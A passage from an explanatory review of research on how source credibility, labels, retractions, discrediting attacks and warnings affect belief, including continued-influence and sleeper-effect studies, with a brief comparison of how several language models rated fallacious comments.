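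Chaiken and Maheswaran found that when the task seemed unimportant, the source alone determined people's attitudes, even if the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak. When the task seemed important and a credible source gave clearly weak arguments, or a poor source gave clearly strong ones, people went by the arguments. If a credible source gave strong arguments or a poor source gave weak ones, the source and the arguments each had their own effect. When the task seemed important but the arguments were ambiguous, the source again affected attitudes, partly by changing how favourably people thought about the arguments.

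Mood may have a similar influence. In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), researchers put students into a happy or sad mood before giving them a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the attitudes of sad students more than those of happy students, and it biased the sad students' thoughts about the message.

Readers can reasonably interpret an ambiguous argument in light of its source. If an article says that burglaries rose "in several districts" after the streetlights changed, the author may have checked every district or picked the worst few, and their record is evidence about which is more likely. But a reader might count that record twice, first by judging the argument weak because the author is unreliable, and then by lowering their belief in the conclusion again for the same reason. Their belief could then fall further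 than the record justifies, even though they have thought carefully about the argument.

This might explain some of the judgments in the Yale experiment, where students were less likely to say that the same facts justified a conclusion when they distrusted the source. But Hovland and Weiss asked for these judgments after the students had finished reading, so some students may have rejected the conclusion first and then criticised the argument because of it.

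### People who already have an opinion

People who already have an opinion about a topic seem to rely less on the source. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of data from experiments that compared credible and non-credible sources, with 4,502 participants in total. It excluded experiments in which the source description had failed to change people's opinion of the source, so the results show how much beliefs about the topic changed when people's opinion of the source had changed.

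Immediately after the message, people agreed with the credible source more than with the other source, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. This means the average person who heard from the credible source agreed more than about 64% of those who heard from the other one. The gap had fallen to 0.21 standard deviations by a later test.

The gap was largest, at 0.75 standard deviations, when people had no existing opinion and little or moderate knowledge of the subject, as with an advertisement for an invented product. It was 0.46 when they knew a lot about the subject but had no opinion on the specific issue. Repeating the message also seemed to narrow the gap, from 0.78 to 0.53, although this difference was just short of statistical significance.

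For familiar controversies such as abortion and gun control, on which people probably already had an opinion, the gap was much smaller, at 0.33 for those with less knowledge and 0.24 for those with more. The difference between these two figures was not significant. Kumkale and colleagues concluded that knowledge and repetition affect people's reliance on a source mainly when they are forming an opinion for the first time. People who already have an opinion can use it to judge the message, however much they know about the subject.

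Personal relevance made no visible difference among people with existing opinions, with a gap of 0.31 when the topic mattered little to them and 0.33 when it mattered a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on exams and trimesters, where relevance seemed to determine whether the source mattered, even though most students probably had some view of the proposals. The meta-analysis included neither experiment. Kumkale and colleagues used only studies that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, which Petty and colleagues didn't do, and Chaiken's paper didn't report enough statistics. A dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, notes that tests of whether relevance makes people process messages without bias have produced "somewhat unstable results".

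The meta-analysis used each study's topic to classify whether people had an existing opinion, but gun control differs from an invented product in many other ways. Only two sets of data covered people with no opinion on a topic that mattered to them, so it provides little evidence on whether relevance changes how much such people rely on a source. Like Hovland and Weiss, it compares good sources with bad ones, so the difference in persuasion includes whatever the good sources added.

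The results suggest that a source label will change beliefs more for a story about an obscure foreign dispute than for one about abortion. A warning about a partisan outlet might therefore have little effect on whether its readers believe its coverage of the issues they care about most.

### Fallacies with human and AI labels

Labels can also affect how well people judge reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because that fear had long saved lives in Nepal. After a short introduction to logical fallacies, participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

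Each participant saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no labels. People had written all the comments with help from AI, regardless of the label. Each article had one fallacious comment and one sound one, so the researchers could show it with either across the study. Participants rated the sound comments at 3.84 on average, with little difference between labels, but the label had a large effect on their ratings of the fallacious ones.

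| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. With the "human" label, the gap was only about 0.5 points, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. The interaction between label and fallacy had a partial eta squared of 0.44, which is very large for a few words about authorship. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

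This study included a neutral comparison, which Hovland and Weiss lacked. Compared with no label, the "human" label raised both ratings of fallacious comments and trust in the commenter, but the "AI" label lowered neither, possibly because people who saw no label already suspected that an AI had written the comments. These results suggest that the "human" label made people less critical. Someone who compared only the two labels might have concluded instead that the "AI" label made people more critical.

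People were nearly as confident when they judged fallacies badly, and their confidence was similar under every label. Only those who saw no label were significantly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones (3.82 points versus 3.93). People who saw either of the labels that put the human first finished about three minutes sooner on average than the rest, in a study that took most people about 26 minutes. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these people relied on the label instead of examining the reasoning, as the heuristic-systematic model would predict.

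The researchers gave the same comments and labels to three language models released in 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The label made almost no difference to how the models separated fallacious comments from sound ones (partial eta squared below 0.01). Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 and Claude 0.66, all smaller gaps than the 1.4 points for people who saw no label, though newer models may do better. The models were more lenient than people toward appeals to nature and tradition, and less lenient toward hasty generalisations and false dilemmas.

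The study's conditions probably made the labels unusually influential. The instructions drew attention to the label, which was the same on all 32 comments, and fallacies were more common than they probably are in real comment sections. The study measured how participants judged the comments' reasoning. A person can find a comment logical and still disagree with it, so the study doesn't show whether participants came to believe the comments' conclusions.

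### Testimony, argument and evidence taken on trust

These results only partly fit the distinction between testimony and argument. If people followed it, a source's credibility would strongly affect how much they believe bare claims, would matter less for evidence they must take on trust, and would hardly matter for arguments they can check. Collins and colleagues note that research on the elaboration likelihood model has mostly treated the source as someone giving testimony. It has paid less attention to the source's role in passing on evidence, except where the source changes how people think about the message.

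People discount a distrusted source when its claims come without supporting arguments. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants found such claims about products less credible when the label said they came from an advertisement than when it named a trustworthy source. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.52). The label mattered more for plausible claims than for implausible ones, which participants doubted whatever the source.

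The Missouri experiment fits less well. When the exam might affect them, students were persuaded by strong arguments and almost ignored the source. Those arguments included statistics from other universities, which the students couldn't check during the experiment. If they thought the high school class was more likely to have got these figures wrong, they should have given them less weight, yet the source changed their support by only 0.03 points. They may have assumed that the class had copied the figures from somewhere reliable. If not, thinking harder about the arguments led them to forget that they were still relying on someone's word.

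Students in the Yale experiment discounted facts they couldn't check. Few could have known in 1951 whether an atomic submarine was practical, and *Pravda*'s article produced no net change in opinion. Students could judge the future of cinemas partly from their own experience, and the source made little difference on that topic. The distinction predicts this pattern, but the steel shortage and antihistamines are harder to classify, and four topics are too few to test the prediction.

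The clearest conflict comes from the fallacies, where the labels made a large difference. They should have made none, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who wrote them. The fallacious comments may have been ambiguous enough that people read them more generously when they thought a person had written them. Even expert annotators often disagreed about the fallacies in the collection the comments came from. Such ambiguity would explain why the labels hardly affected the sound comments, but people would still have relied on the source for something they could have checked.

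People may therefore discount a source too much in some cases and too little in others. A reader who pays little attention may reject a good argument because of a warning, while a careful reader may accept an unreliable source's figures because they make a good argument. A direct test would need to vary how trustworthy the source is, vary whether readers can verify its evidence, and include a group who saw the message with no source. None of these experiments did all three.

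## Does discrediting a source undo a claim already heard?

People often learn that a source is unreliable only after hearing its claims. A patient may read that a drug works and then discover that its maker pays the researcher who recommended it. Psychologists use the term "source discreditation" for an attack on a source's credibility after the source has made a claim. In experiments with invented news reports, such attacks have removed more than half of the claim's influence. Some influence usually remains, however, and a few studies have found no effect.

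### The continued influence experiment

Researchers usually measure the remaining influence with a method first developed to study retractions. In one widely used story, participants read a series of messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. They first read that a storeroom contained oil paint and gas cylinders, then read a correction stating that the room held nothing flammable. Afterward they answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions or how the company could have avoided the fire. Those who blame the paint or the gas are still using the retracted claim. Researchers measure this continued influence effect by comparing people who read the correction with a group that never saw the claim.

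In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. A plain correction cut the number of references to the paint and gas to about a third. But 27% of the people who read that correction remembered it and still blamed the paint or gas at least once.

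### Two memory explanations

One explanation, known as model updating, is that people build a mental model of how a story's events fit together. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the explosions and the thick, oily smoke. The correction removes this cause without offering another, so readers may keep the version that makes sense. If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies a different cause, such as arson.

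The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that people store the correction but don't always recall it. A question about explosions quickly brings gas cylinders to mind, but remembering that there weren't any takes separate effort and can fail.

People may also disbelieve the correction, which can be rational if its source seems less reliable than the original one. But disbelief doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021), 68 students rated the credibility of each message in several stories as they read it. Twenty-three students gave a retraction from a trustworthy source the highest rating, but their reliance on the retracted claim still averaged 4.83 out of 10, compared with 3.13 across all students for stories that never contained the claim.

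Both memory explanations suggest that attacking a source should work less well than correcting its claim. Suppose readers learn that the person who reported the gas cylinders had a grudge against the company. This doesn't remove the cylinders from the story, and it weakens their belief in the claim only if they later remember who reported it. Bayes' rule implies the same order, because a trusted correction is evidence against the claim itself.

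### Attacking the source and correcting the claim

Ecker and colleagues compared the two approaches in their study of 292 people. Each read five invented news reports, on topics including a menopause treatment, a new mine in Western Australia and the closure of a London restaurant. In the menopause report, a researcher called Alana Rivett said that a blood pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms.

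Each report had five versions, and every participant saw one report in each version. One version left out the false claim, and another left it unchallenged. In the other three versions of the menopause report, a gynaecologist said that the claim was false, revealed that the drug's maker funded Rivett's research, or did both. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants answered questions that measured how far they relied on the claim.

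Revealing the conflict of interest removed 62% of the claims' influence. The correction removed 82%, leaving average reliance at 4.62 out of 10. Using both removed 98%, leaving reliance at 4.17, compared with 4.11 for reports without the claim. Partial eta squared was 0.27 for revealing the conflict, 0.35 for the correction, and a small 0.03 for the difference between them. (The paper lists 0.53 for the correction, but this doesn't match its own test statistic.)

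Ecker and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the claim's influence, because reliance was not significantly higher than in reports without the claim. However, the interval implied by their test statistic is consistent with up to about 13% of the influence remaining, so the combination removed most of it, but possibly not all.

The attack and the correction together also had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. This was almost inevitable, because separately they removed 62% and 82% of the claim's influence, which adds up to more than 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the attack and the correction work in the same way.

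The attack revealed a conflict of interest, but it also suggested dishonesty, because the gynaecologist said that Rivett had failed to disclose the funding. She also said that Rivett's claims "should therefore be disregarded", as she did in the versions with a correction. She was telling participants what to conclude, and they may have inferred what answers the researchers expected. A notice that only named the funder might have had a smaller effect.

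### People, outlets and poor track records

The second experiment used milder wording. In one version, participants read that the source had a conflict of interest, which "calls into question" its claims. In another, they read that the source had a history of false, unfounded and misleading claims, which "raises doubts" about this one. The source was a person, such as Rivett, for 281 participants and an invented media outlet, such as *Frontier Magazine*, for 283. No version included a correction.

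| What participants read | Reliance, person as source | Reliance, outlet as source |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| Claim, unchallenged | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| Claim, then conflict of interest | 5.09 (56% of influence removed) | 5.18 (63% removed) |
| Claim, then poor track record | 4.71 (70% removed) | 5.30 (58% removed) |

These percentages are close to the 62% in the first experiment, so the instruction to disregard the claim probably wasn't the main reason the attack worked. But even the milder wording linked the source's fault to the claim. A reliability rating beside an outlet's name usually leaves readers to make that link themselves.

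Ecker and colleagues found that the poor track record was slightly more effective than the conflict of interest when the source was a person (partial eta squared = 0.009), and that there was no clear difference when the source was an outlet. They had expected the conflict of interest to work better, because it gave a specific reason to doubt the source on that subject.

The track record also reduced reliance more when the source was a person than when it was an outlet, though this difference too was tiny (0.008). Ecker and colleagues suggest that readers may be more forgiving of outlets because they publish a lot of material by many authors and often report events before the facts are clear.

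All four attacks lowered the source's credibility ratings (by 1.84 to 2.97 points out of 10) more than they lowered reliance on the claim (by 1.41 to 1.92 points). The difference doesn't show that opinions of the source were easier to change, because reliance could fall by only about 2.5 points before it reached the level of people who had never seen the claim, and the credibility ratings had no such limit.

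The attacks also made people doubt claims that nobody had challenged. Participants rated how much they would believe the same source if it made new claims, for example that another drug was highly effective against polycystic ovary syndrome. Their belief fell by 1.19 to 1.76 points. If the source is usually wrong, this saves fact-checkers from rebutting each new claim. But the new claims were invented too, so the experiment can't show whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones.

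Ecker and colleagues warn that people who spread falsehoods can also discredit trustworthy sources. An unfair attack is itself a false claim about someone, and the evidence is mixed on whether retracting it can repair the damage. Ecker and Antonio cite Thorson (2016), who found that false allegations continued to influence people after a correction, and Ecker and Rodricks (2020), who found no such influence on people's stated impressions of others. Cone, Flaharty and Ferguson (2019) found that people's willingness to correct their impression of someone depends on how believable they find the new evidence.

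### Dishonesty and incompetence

The attacks that worked in these experiments mostly suggested that the source was willing to mislead people. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared such attacks with attacks on competence. Their participants were 439 American college students and, in a second experiment, 199 adults from across the United States. They read claims by named scientists, for example that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence criticising the scientist or the study.

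Participants rated how true they thought each claim was on a six-point scale. The table shows how much less true, on average, people who saw criticism rated a claim than people who saw the same claim without it.

| Criticism | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
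| The product's maker has paid the scientist for years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| The scientist's university had very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The first four criticisms had moderate effects of 0.39 to 0.65 standard deviations and did not differ significantly from one another. Neither attack on competence had a significant effect after Barnes and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests.

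This suggests that people care more about whether a source is honest than about whether it is competent. But the fabrication charge was also better supported, since an ethics committee had confirmed it, whereas the charge of sloppiness was only the opinion of other researchers. The standards of a scientist's university may also be weak evidence about work done years later. People might take incompetence more seriously if they had better evidence of it. In Ecker and colleagues' study, a poor track record, which could have reflected either carelessness or dishonesty, removed 58% to 70% of the claim's influence.

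People also didn't distinguish clearly between an attack on the source and a fault in the evidence. Made-up data provide no support for a claim, but a scientist who made up data for an earlier paper might still have been honest in the present study. But participants reacted at least as strongly to the earlier fabrication. They may have treated it as a sign of the scientist's character and discounted everything the scientist said.

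Barnes and colleagues found that criticising the study worked no better than revealing a conflict of interest, while Ecker and colleagues found that a correction worked better. This is probably because the criticisms were weaker than a correction. A study without a control group can't support the claim, but the claim may still be true. In Ecker and colleagues' correction, a gynaecologist said outright that the claim was false.

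### Who has to be trusted for a retraction to work

An attack on a source is itself a claim, so its effect may depend on who makes it. Ecker and colleagues expect attacks to work only if people find the attacker at least somewhat credible. They didn't test this, but other researchers have asked a similar question about retractions.

Guillory (2012), in *Testing the role of source credibility on memory for inferences*, reported that people relied less on a political claim when the person correcting it was high in both trustworthiness and expertise. Trustworthiness alone also reduced their reliance on the claim, but expertise alone didn't. Guillory and Geraci reported the same pattern in a 2013 article, using a story about a politician who had supposedly taken a bribe.

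The test of expertise has a problem, because the experts who denied the bribe included the politician and his campaign manager, who would both want to deny it whether or not it had happened. Ecker and Antonio also point out that knowing about politics doesn't tell anyone whether a particular bribe was paid, since a person would need to have been there to know.

Ecker and Antonio used six stories and chose sources for the retractions that people in a pilot study had rated for expertise and trustworthiness. In one story, reports blamed a mining company for dead fish in a river, and someone such as a mine employee or a water department biologist denied it. Among 53 students, reliance on the original claims averaged 5.31 out of 10 when there was no retraction.

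| Source of the retraction | Low expertise | High expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Low trustworthiness | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| High trustworthiness | 4.37 | 4.33 |

In the first experiment, trustworthiness had a clear effect (partial eta squared = 0.14) and expertise had none. But in the second, where 68 students rated each message as they read, no retraction reduced reliance on the claim. Reliance was 4.93 without a retraction, 5.24 when a trustworthy source retracted the claim and 5.88 when an untrustworthy one did. Ecker and Antonio suspect that having to rate the messages made the students unusually sceptical of the retractions. Both samples were small, so the finding on trustworthiness needs more support, and the first experiment could have missed a modest effect of expertise.

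Susmann and Wegener (2022) found in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability* that expertise can matter if the source has nothing to gain. They told 226 people the warehouse story, in which a police investigator reported no evidence of anything flammable in the room. Some participants read that he had investigated hundreds of fires, and others that this was his first. Some also read that he owned a lot of company stock, which would lose value if the flammable materials had been there.

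When the investigator had no stake in the company, people who read that he was experienced believed the original claim about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale than people who read that he was a novice, after adjusting for how trustworthy they found him. When he owned stock, his experience made no significant difference to belief in the claim. In a second study, with 353 students, expertise again made the retraction more believable only when the investigator had no financial interest.

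This pattern is reasonable, because an expert's knowledge is of little use to an audience if the expert may be hiding the truth. It also explains why earlier experiments found no effect of expertise when their experts had something to gain. A fact-checker who wants to discredit a source may therefore need to look impartial before their expertise has any effect.

In Susmann and Wegener's first study, the experience of an investigator with no stake in the company lowered people's stated belief in the claim but did not significantly change how often they used it to explain the fire. The two measures correlated at only 0.53. People who say they no longer believe a claim may still use it when they have to explain something.

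Not every study finds that the person making the retraction matters. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) found that the reliability of a correction's source mattered only when participants had first been taught how to resist misinformation (an "inoculation"). Ecker and Antonio also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, in which the misinformation's continued influence depended strongly on the credibility of its original source but not significantly on the credibility of the retraction's source. If so, discreditation has an advantage because it targets the original source.

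### Why some attacks make no difference

The evidence conflicts most on whether attacking the source adds anything to a correction. According to Ecker and colleagues, *Mechanisms in continued influence* (Westbrook, Wegener and Susmann, 2023) found that a correction alone lowered people's opinion of the original source, and that adding an explicit attack made the correction more effective. Ecker and colleagues' first experiment had a similar result: adding an attack to the correction removed a further 16% of the claim's influence.

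Connor Desai and Reimers found no such benefit. Telling participants that the false claim about the paint and gas had come from a deliberate lie or an honest mistake made the correction no more effective than telling them only that the claim was false. This may be because learning that one person lied makes readers suspicious of everyone in the story, including the person making the correction.

But this result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. People who read about the lie referred to the paint or gas 1.05 times as often as people who read the plain correction, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.47. At the lower end, the explanation would have removed a third of the references that remained after the plain correction, or about 11% of the claim's original influence. Ecker and colleagues' estimate of 16% is uncertain too (the interval is roughly 5% to 28%), so the two studies may not disagree.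 Connor Desai and Reimers repeated their test with a second story, about a van crash, but each group had only about 20 people. The plain correction also removed nearly all references to the false claim in that story, which left little for an explanation to improve.

Their experiments always combined an attack on the source with a correction, so they don't show what an attack does on its own. Lagnado and Harvey (2008) tested discrediting without a correction and found that mock jurors dismissed the evidence of a witness who had a long-standing grudge against the suspect.

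In an experiment by Green and Donahue (2011), which Connor Desai and Reimers describe, participants read a report and then learned either that its author had made it up or that it was inaccurate because of a mix-up. They thought worse of the author who had lied, but the report continued to influence their beliefs equally in both cases.

Ecker and colleagues also describe a study by Wood and colleagues (2023) that tested attacks on a real group. Correcting false claims about COVID-19 reduced false beliefs if the person making the correction was credible, but discrediting opponents of vaccination had no effect. Ecker and colleagues suggest that merely disparaging a source is unlikely to work. Participants probably also had opinions about vaccines and their opponents beforehand. Those who distrusted the opponents would have learned little from the attack, and those who sympathised with them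 had reason to distrust the attacker.

By contrast, Ecker and colleagues' participants knew nothing about Rivett or *Frontier Magazine* until they read the report. Immediately after reading the claim, they learned a specific fact that gave them a reason to doubt the source, and the fact's relevance was explained to them. An attack on a familiar source has to change people's existing opinion, and it may not give them such a clear reason to change it. Experiments would need to vary these features one at a time to show which matter most.

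## Does it matter when the warning comes, and does it last?

In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, the claim, the attack on its source and the test all came close together. In other settings, a warning may come before the claim or long after it, and people may need to remember it for weeks. The timing of a warning can affect how much it changes beliefs at first and how quickly that effect fades.

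### Warning witnesses before and after

Much of the evidence on timing comes from research on eyewitness memory. In a typical experiment, people watch slides of a car accident and then read an account of it that contains errors, such as a stop sign where the slides showed a yield sign. Many later report seeing the stop sign. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

People who are warned before they read an account can read it critically. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) found that the misinformation effect almost disappeared when people knew that the account came from the driver's lawyer. Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982) told participants that an inexperienced police cadet had written the account. This warning reduced the effect when participants heard it before reading the account, but not when they heard it afterward.

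Later experiments found that late warnings can work too. Echterhoff, Hussy and Hirst (2005), in *How eyewitnesses resist misinformation*, discredited the source of an account after people had read it. In one experiment, they revealed that the account was a driver's court testimony, in which she had to explain an accident from her point of view. This substantially reduced the misinformation effect. Attacks on a source's competence worked about as well as attacks on its neutrality, unlike in Barnes and colleagues' study.

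*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which the warning came immediately before the memory test. The table shows average results from the studies that compared warned and unwarned people.

| Outcome | No warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the false detail after reading it | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| Reported the false detail without having read it | 17.7% | 19.5% |
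| Remembered the true detail after reading a false one | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Remembered the true detail without reading a false one | 74.7% | 71.4% |

Without a warning, reading a false detail made people 24.6 points more likely to report it. With a warning, it made them only about 9 points more likely, so the warning removed 63% of the false detail's influence. By the same calculation, the warning removed 65% of the damage to people's memory of the true detail.

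Blank and Launay also report that warnings cut the misinformation effect to 43% of its original size. They got that figure by dividing one odds ratio by another (2.10 by 4.84 for reports of false details). This makes warnings look less effective because it treats an odds ratio of zero as no effect, when a ratio of 1 means no effect.

Warnings that discredited the source worked no better or worse than other warnings, but only five of the papers used them, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference. Three papers used warnings that explained why the researchers had planted errors in the account, and these left no significant misinformation effect. Higham et al. (2017) point out that some late warnings eliminate the effect while others leave much of it in place.

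### Why a late warning can work, and what it costs

By the time people get a warning just before a memory test, they have already read the account, so the warning can only change how they search their memory or what they choose to report. Some witnesses may remember the yield sign but assume the written account is more accurate. Others may accept the first sign that comes to mind, or wrongly think they saw the stop sign in the slides. A warning gives all of them a reason to look for another answer and consider whether each one came from the slides or the account.

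Readers of a news story usually have no memory of the event itself. If an outlet's report is all someone knows about the number of local burglaries, a late warning can make them less sure of the report but can't help them recall the true number. Blank and Launay doubt that these warnings would transfer directly to corrections of false reports.

A late warning may also lead people to reject true details. Witnesses who can't tell whether a familiar detail came from the event or from the discredited account may leave it out to be safe. Echterhoff and colleagues called this problem "tainted truth" in 2007. In the meta-analysis, memory for details that the account hadn't distorted fell by 3.3 points after a warning. This loss was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the 11.8-point gain for distorted details.

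Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the source was wrong. If both estimates are correct, a warning would make people remember fewer details correctly overall whenever the account had distorted fewer than about 22% of the details. Still, a witness can reasonably leave out a true detail if the discredited account was their only reason to believe it.

### What counts as a sleeper effect

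Even a warning that works at first may wear off. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield introduced the term "sleeper effect" in 1949, after studying soldiers who had watched a US Army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between these soldiers and others who hadn't seen it was greater after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists later used the term for cases in which a message that people had at first discounted gained influence over time.

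The invented figures below illustrate three possible patterns of results. People who never see the streetlight story have an average belief of 40 throughout.

| Pattern | Trusted source, at first and later | Distrusted source, at first and later |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 60, then 52 | 42, then 50 |
| Relative sleeper effect | 60, then 50 | 48, then 48 |
| Fading boomerang | 60, then 52 | 32, then 39 |

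In an absolute sleeper effect, people come to believe a distrusted source's claim more than they did at first, and the rise is larger than any among people who never saw the message. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap in influence between the trusted and distrusted sources narrows without such a rise, usually because the trusted source loses influence. In a fading boomerang, people first move away from the distrusted source's claim, then drift back toward what they would have believed without the message.

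Only a comparison with people who never saw the message can tell these patterns apart, and Hovland and Weiss had none.

A relative sleeper effect is enough to make a label nearly useless. Suppose the trusted source in the second row were an unlabelled report and the distrusted source a labelled one. The label would lower belief by 12 points at first but by only 2 points later. This would happen without any rise in belief in the labelled claim, because people who saw the claim without the label would come to believe it less.

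### Three explanations

The first explanation was that people forget the source sooner than the content. But most of the students could still name the source weeks later. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people remember the source and the content but stop connecting them. A student might remember, if asked, that an article about submarines came from *Pravda*, but not think of *Pravda* when answering a question about submarines.

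*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) proposed a third explanation, differential decay. On this account, the message and the warning push belief in opposite directions, but the warning's effect fades faster. Suppose the message adds 20 points to belief and the warning subtracts 20, so belief doesn't change at first. If 60% of the message's effect remains after six weeks but only 20% of the warning's does, belief will then be 12 − 4 = 8 points higher than without either.

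The explanations make different predictions about the order of the message and the warning. When people hear two opposing messages in quick succession, the second often has more influence immediately and the first has more influence later. Differential decay therefore predicts a sleeper effect when the warning follows the message. If the warning comes first, people may argue against the message as they read it, so the message never gains its full influence and people are more likely to remember it together with the warning. The dissociation explanation gives no obvious reason why order should matter.

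### Looking for the effect

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, found no absolute sleeper effect in seven experiments with 656 people. Participants heard arguments against penicillin or annual medical check-ups, or in favour of large daily doses of vitamin C. In the first two experiments, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist". In the other five, the researchers warned participants that the content was not necessarily factual.

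Agreement with the distrusted messages barely changed over 10 to 14 days. Together, the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a rise as small as half a point on a 15-point scale, so they would probably have found a substantial effect if there was one. Agreement with the vitamin C message did rise, but this was an initial backfire wearing off. People who heard the message at first agreed with its position less than people who never heard it, and they still agreed less at the end.

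Gillig and Greenwald also found that no earlier study had reported a statistically significant rise in a distrusted source's influence. Researchers had instead relied on the narrowing gap between trusted and distrusted sources, which could come entirely from the trusted source losing influence.

In most of the early studies, people learned about the source before they read the message. Pratkanis and colleagues varied this order in 17 experiments. The first 16 used short messages on a computer, with delays of less than an hour, and included 26 tests for a sleeper effect. Agreement rose over the delay by a tiny but statistically significant amount across the 13 tests in which the warning followed the message (d = 0.065, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), but did not change significantly across the 13 in which the warning came before or with the message (d = −0.016).

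Their last experiment repeated a study by Gruder and colleagues (1978), one of the few to have found an absolute sleeper effect. Students read a magazine article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. In a note placed before or after the article, the editor said new research showed that the article's conclusion was false and the opposite was true. The researchers also made the article's wording pushy to provoke resistance. Six weeks later, an interviewer phoned the students for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

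When the note followed the article, students at first held about the same opinion as those who had read nothing on the subject, but their agreement with the article then rose significantly (d = 0.30). When the note came first, the article was moderately persuasive from the start, and its influence then fell slightly. Only 8.4% of students could correctly recall what the note said.

The late note therefore worked better at first, but its effect faded. This experiment used only one topic, but if the pattern holds more widely, the best place for a warning depends on when people will act on the message. A notice at the end of an article might do more for someone deciding whether to share it immediately, but it might have no advantage for someone who will vote in six weeks.

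### Pooling the evidence

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 data sets in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found a relative sleeper effect on average, but no absolute one. The table shows the average change in agreement between the first test and a later one.

| Group | Change in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
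| Message with a reason to discount it | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 |
| Message alone | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to +0.20 |

Agreement with the discounted messages rose significantly, but rose just as much among people who had seen no message. There was also no sign that the messages backfired. Right after the message, people who had a reason to discount it still agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who hadn't seen it.

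Agreement rose over time, a pattern called an absolute sleeper effect, when the warning came after the message and people had been more able or motivated to think about the message, for example because they had read it twice or cared about the topic. The rise was about 0.25 standard deviations, and it was larger when the warning had initially cancelled more of the message's influence. This fits the idea that people must absorb a persuasive message before they reject it.

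But these conditions rarely occurred separately, and most of the evidence for them comes from one article. In ten datasets, the warning came last and the topic was relevant to participants. Eight of those used the same argument against the four-day week, and a ninth, on a traffic rule, showed no rise.

The effect also depended on the kind of warning. Agreement rose by 0.22 standard deviations when a notice disputed the message itself, but by only 0.02 (interval −0.04 to 0.08) when people learned that the source lacked credibility. Even when they learned this after the message, the rise was 0.09 (interval −0.03 to 0.21). Most of the evidence for an absolute sleeper effect therefore concerns notices that dispute the message, and there is much less reason to expect belief in a claim to rebound after a warning about its source.

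### When people remember the source instead

Sleeper effects can also work in favour of a trusted source. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) argue that what people remember later depends on what they paid attention to. They showed 215 students two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one giving its arguments and the other describing its candidates. Some students saw strong arguments and unimpressive candidates, while others saw weak arguments and credible candidates.

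After the students rated the party, the researchers asked some of them more questions about the arguments and others more about the candidates. About 45 minutes later, the students rated the party again. The table shows the change on a scale from −5 to 5.

| Advertisements | Attention on the arguments | Attention on the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, unimpressive candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
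| Weak arguments, credible candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |

Support for the party rose when students had focused on its better feature. Credible candidates could therefore gain support over time despite weak arguments, the reverse of the usual sleeper effect. A second experiment, with 74 students, had similar results, except that support for the unimpressive candidates with strong arguments stayed level when students focused on the candidates. Students also remembered more of whatever they had focused on. A third experiment, with a two-week delay and a different topic, again found both kinds of sleeper effect.

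In the first two experiments, paying attention to a poor source prevented a rebound, which is the most relevant result for labels. A label's effect may therefore last longer if the label makes people think about who is speaking than if they only glance at it. But the unimpressive candidates were part-time students who hadn't chosen a main subject, so they were inexperienced but weren't necessarily dishonest. These experiments also compared initial support with the middle of the scale instead of with a group who saw no advertisements.

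### Repetition

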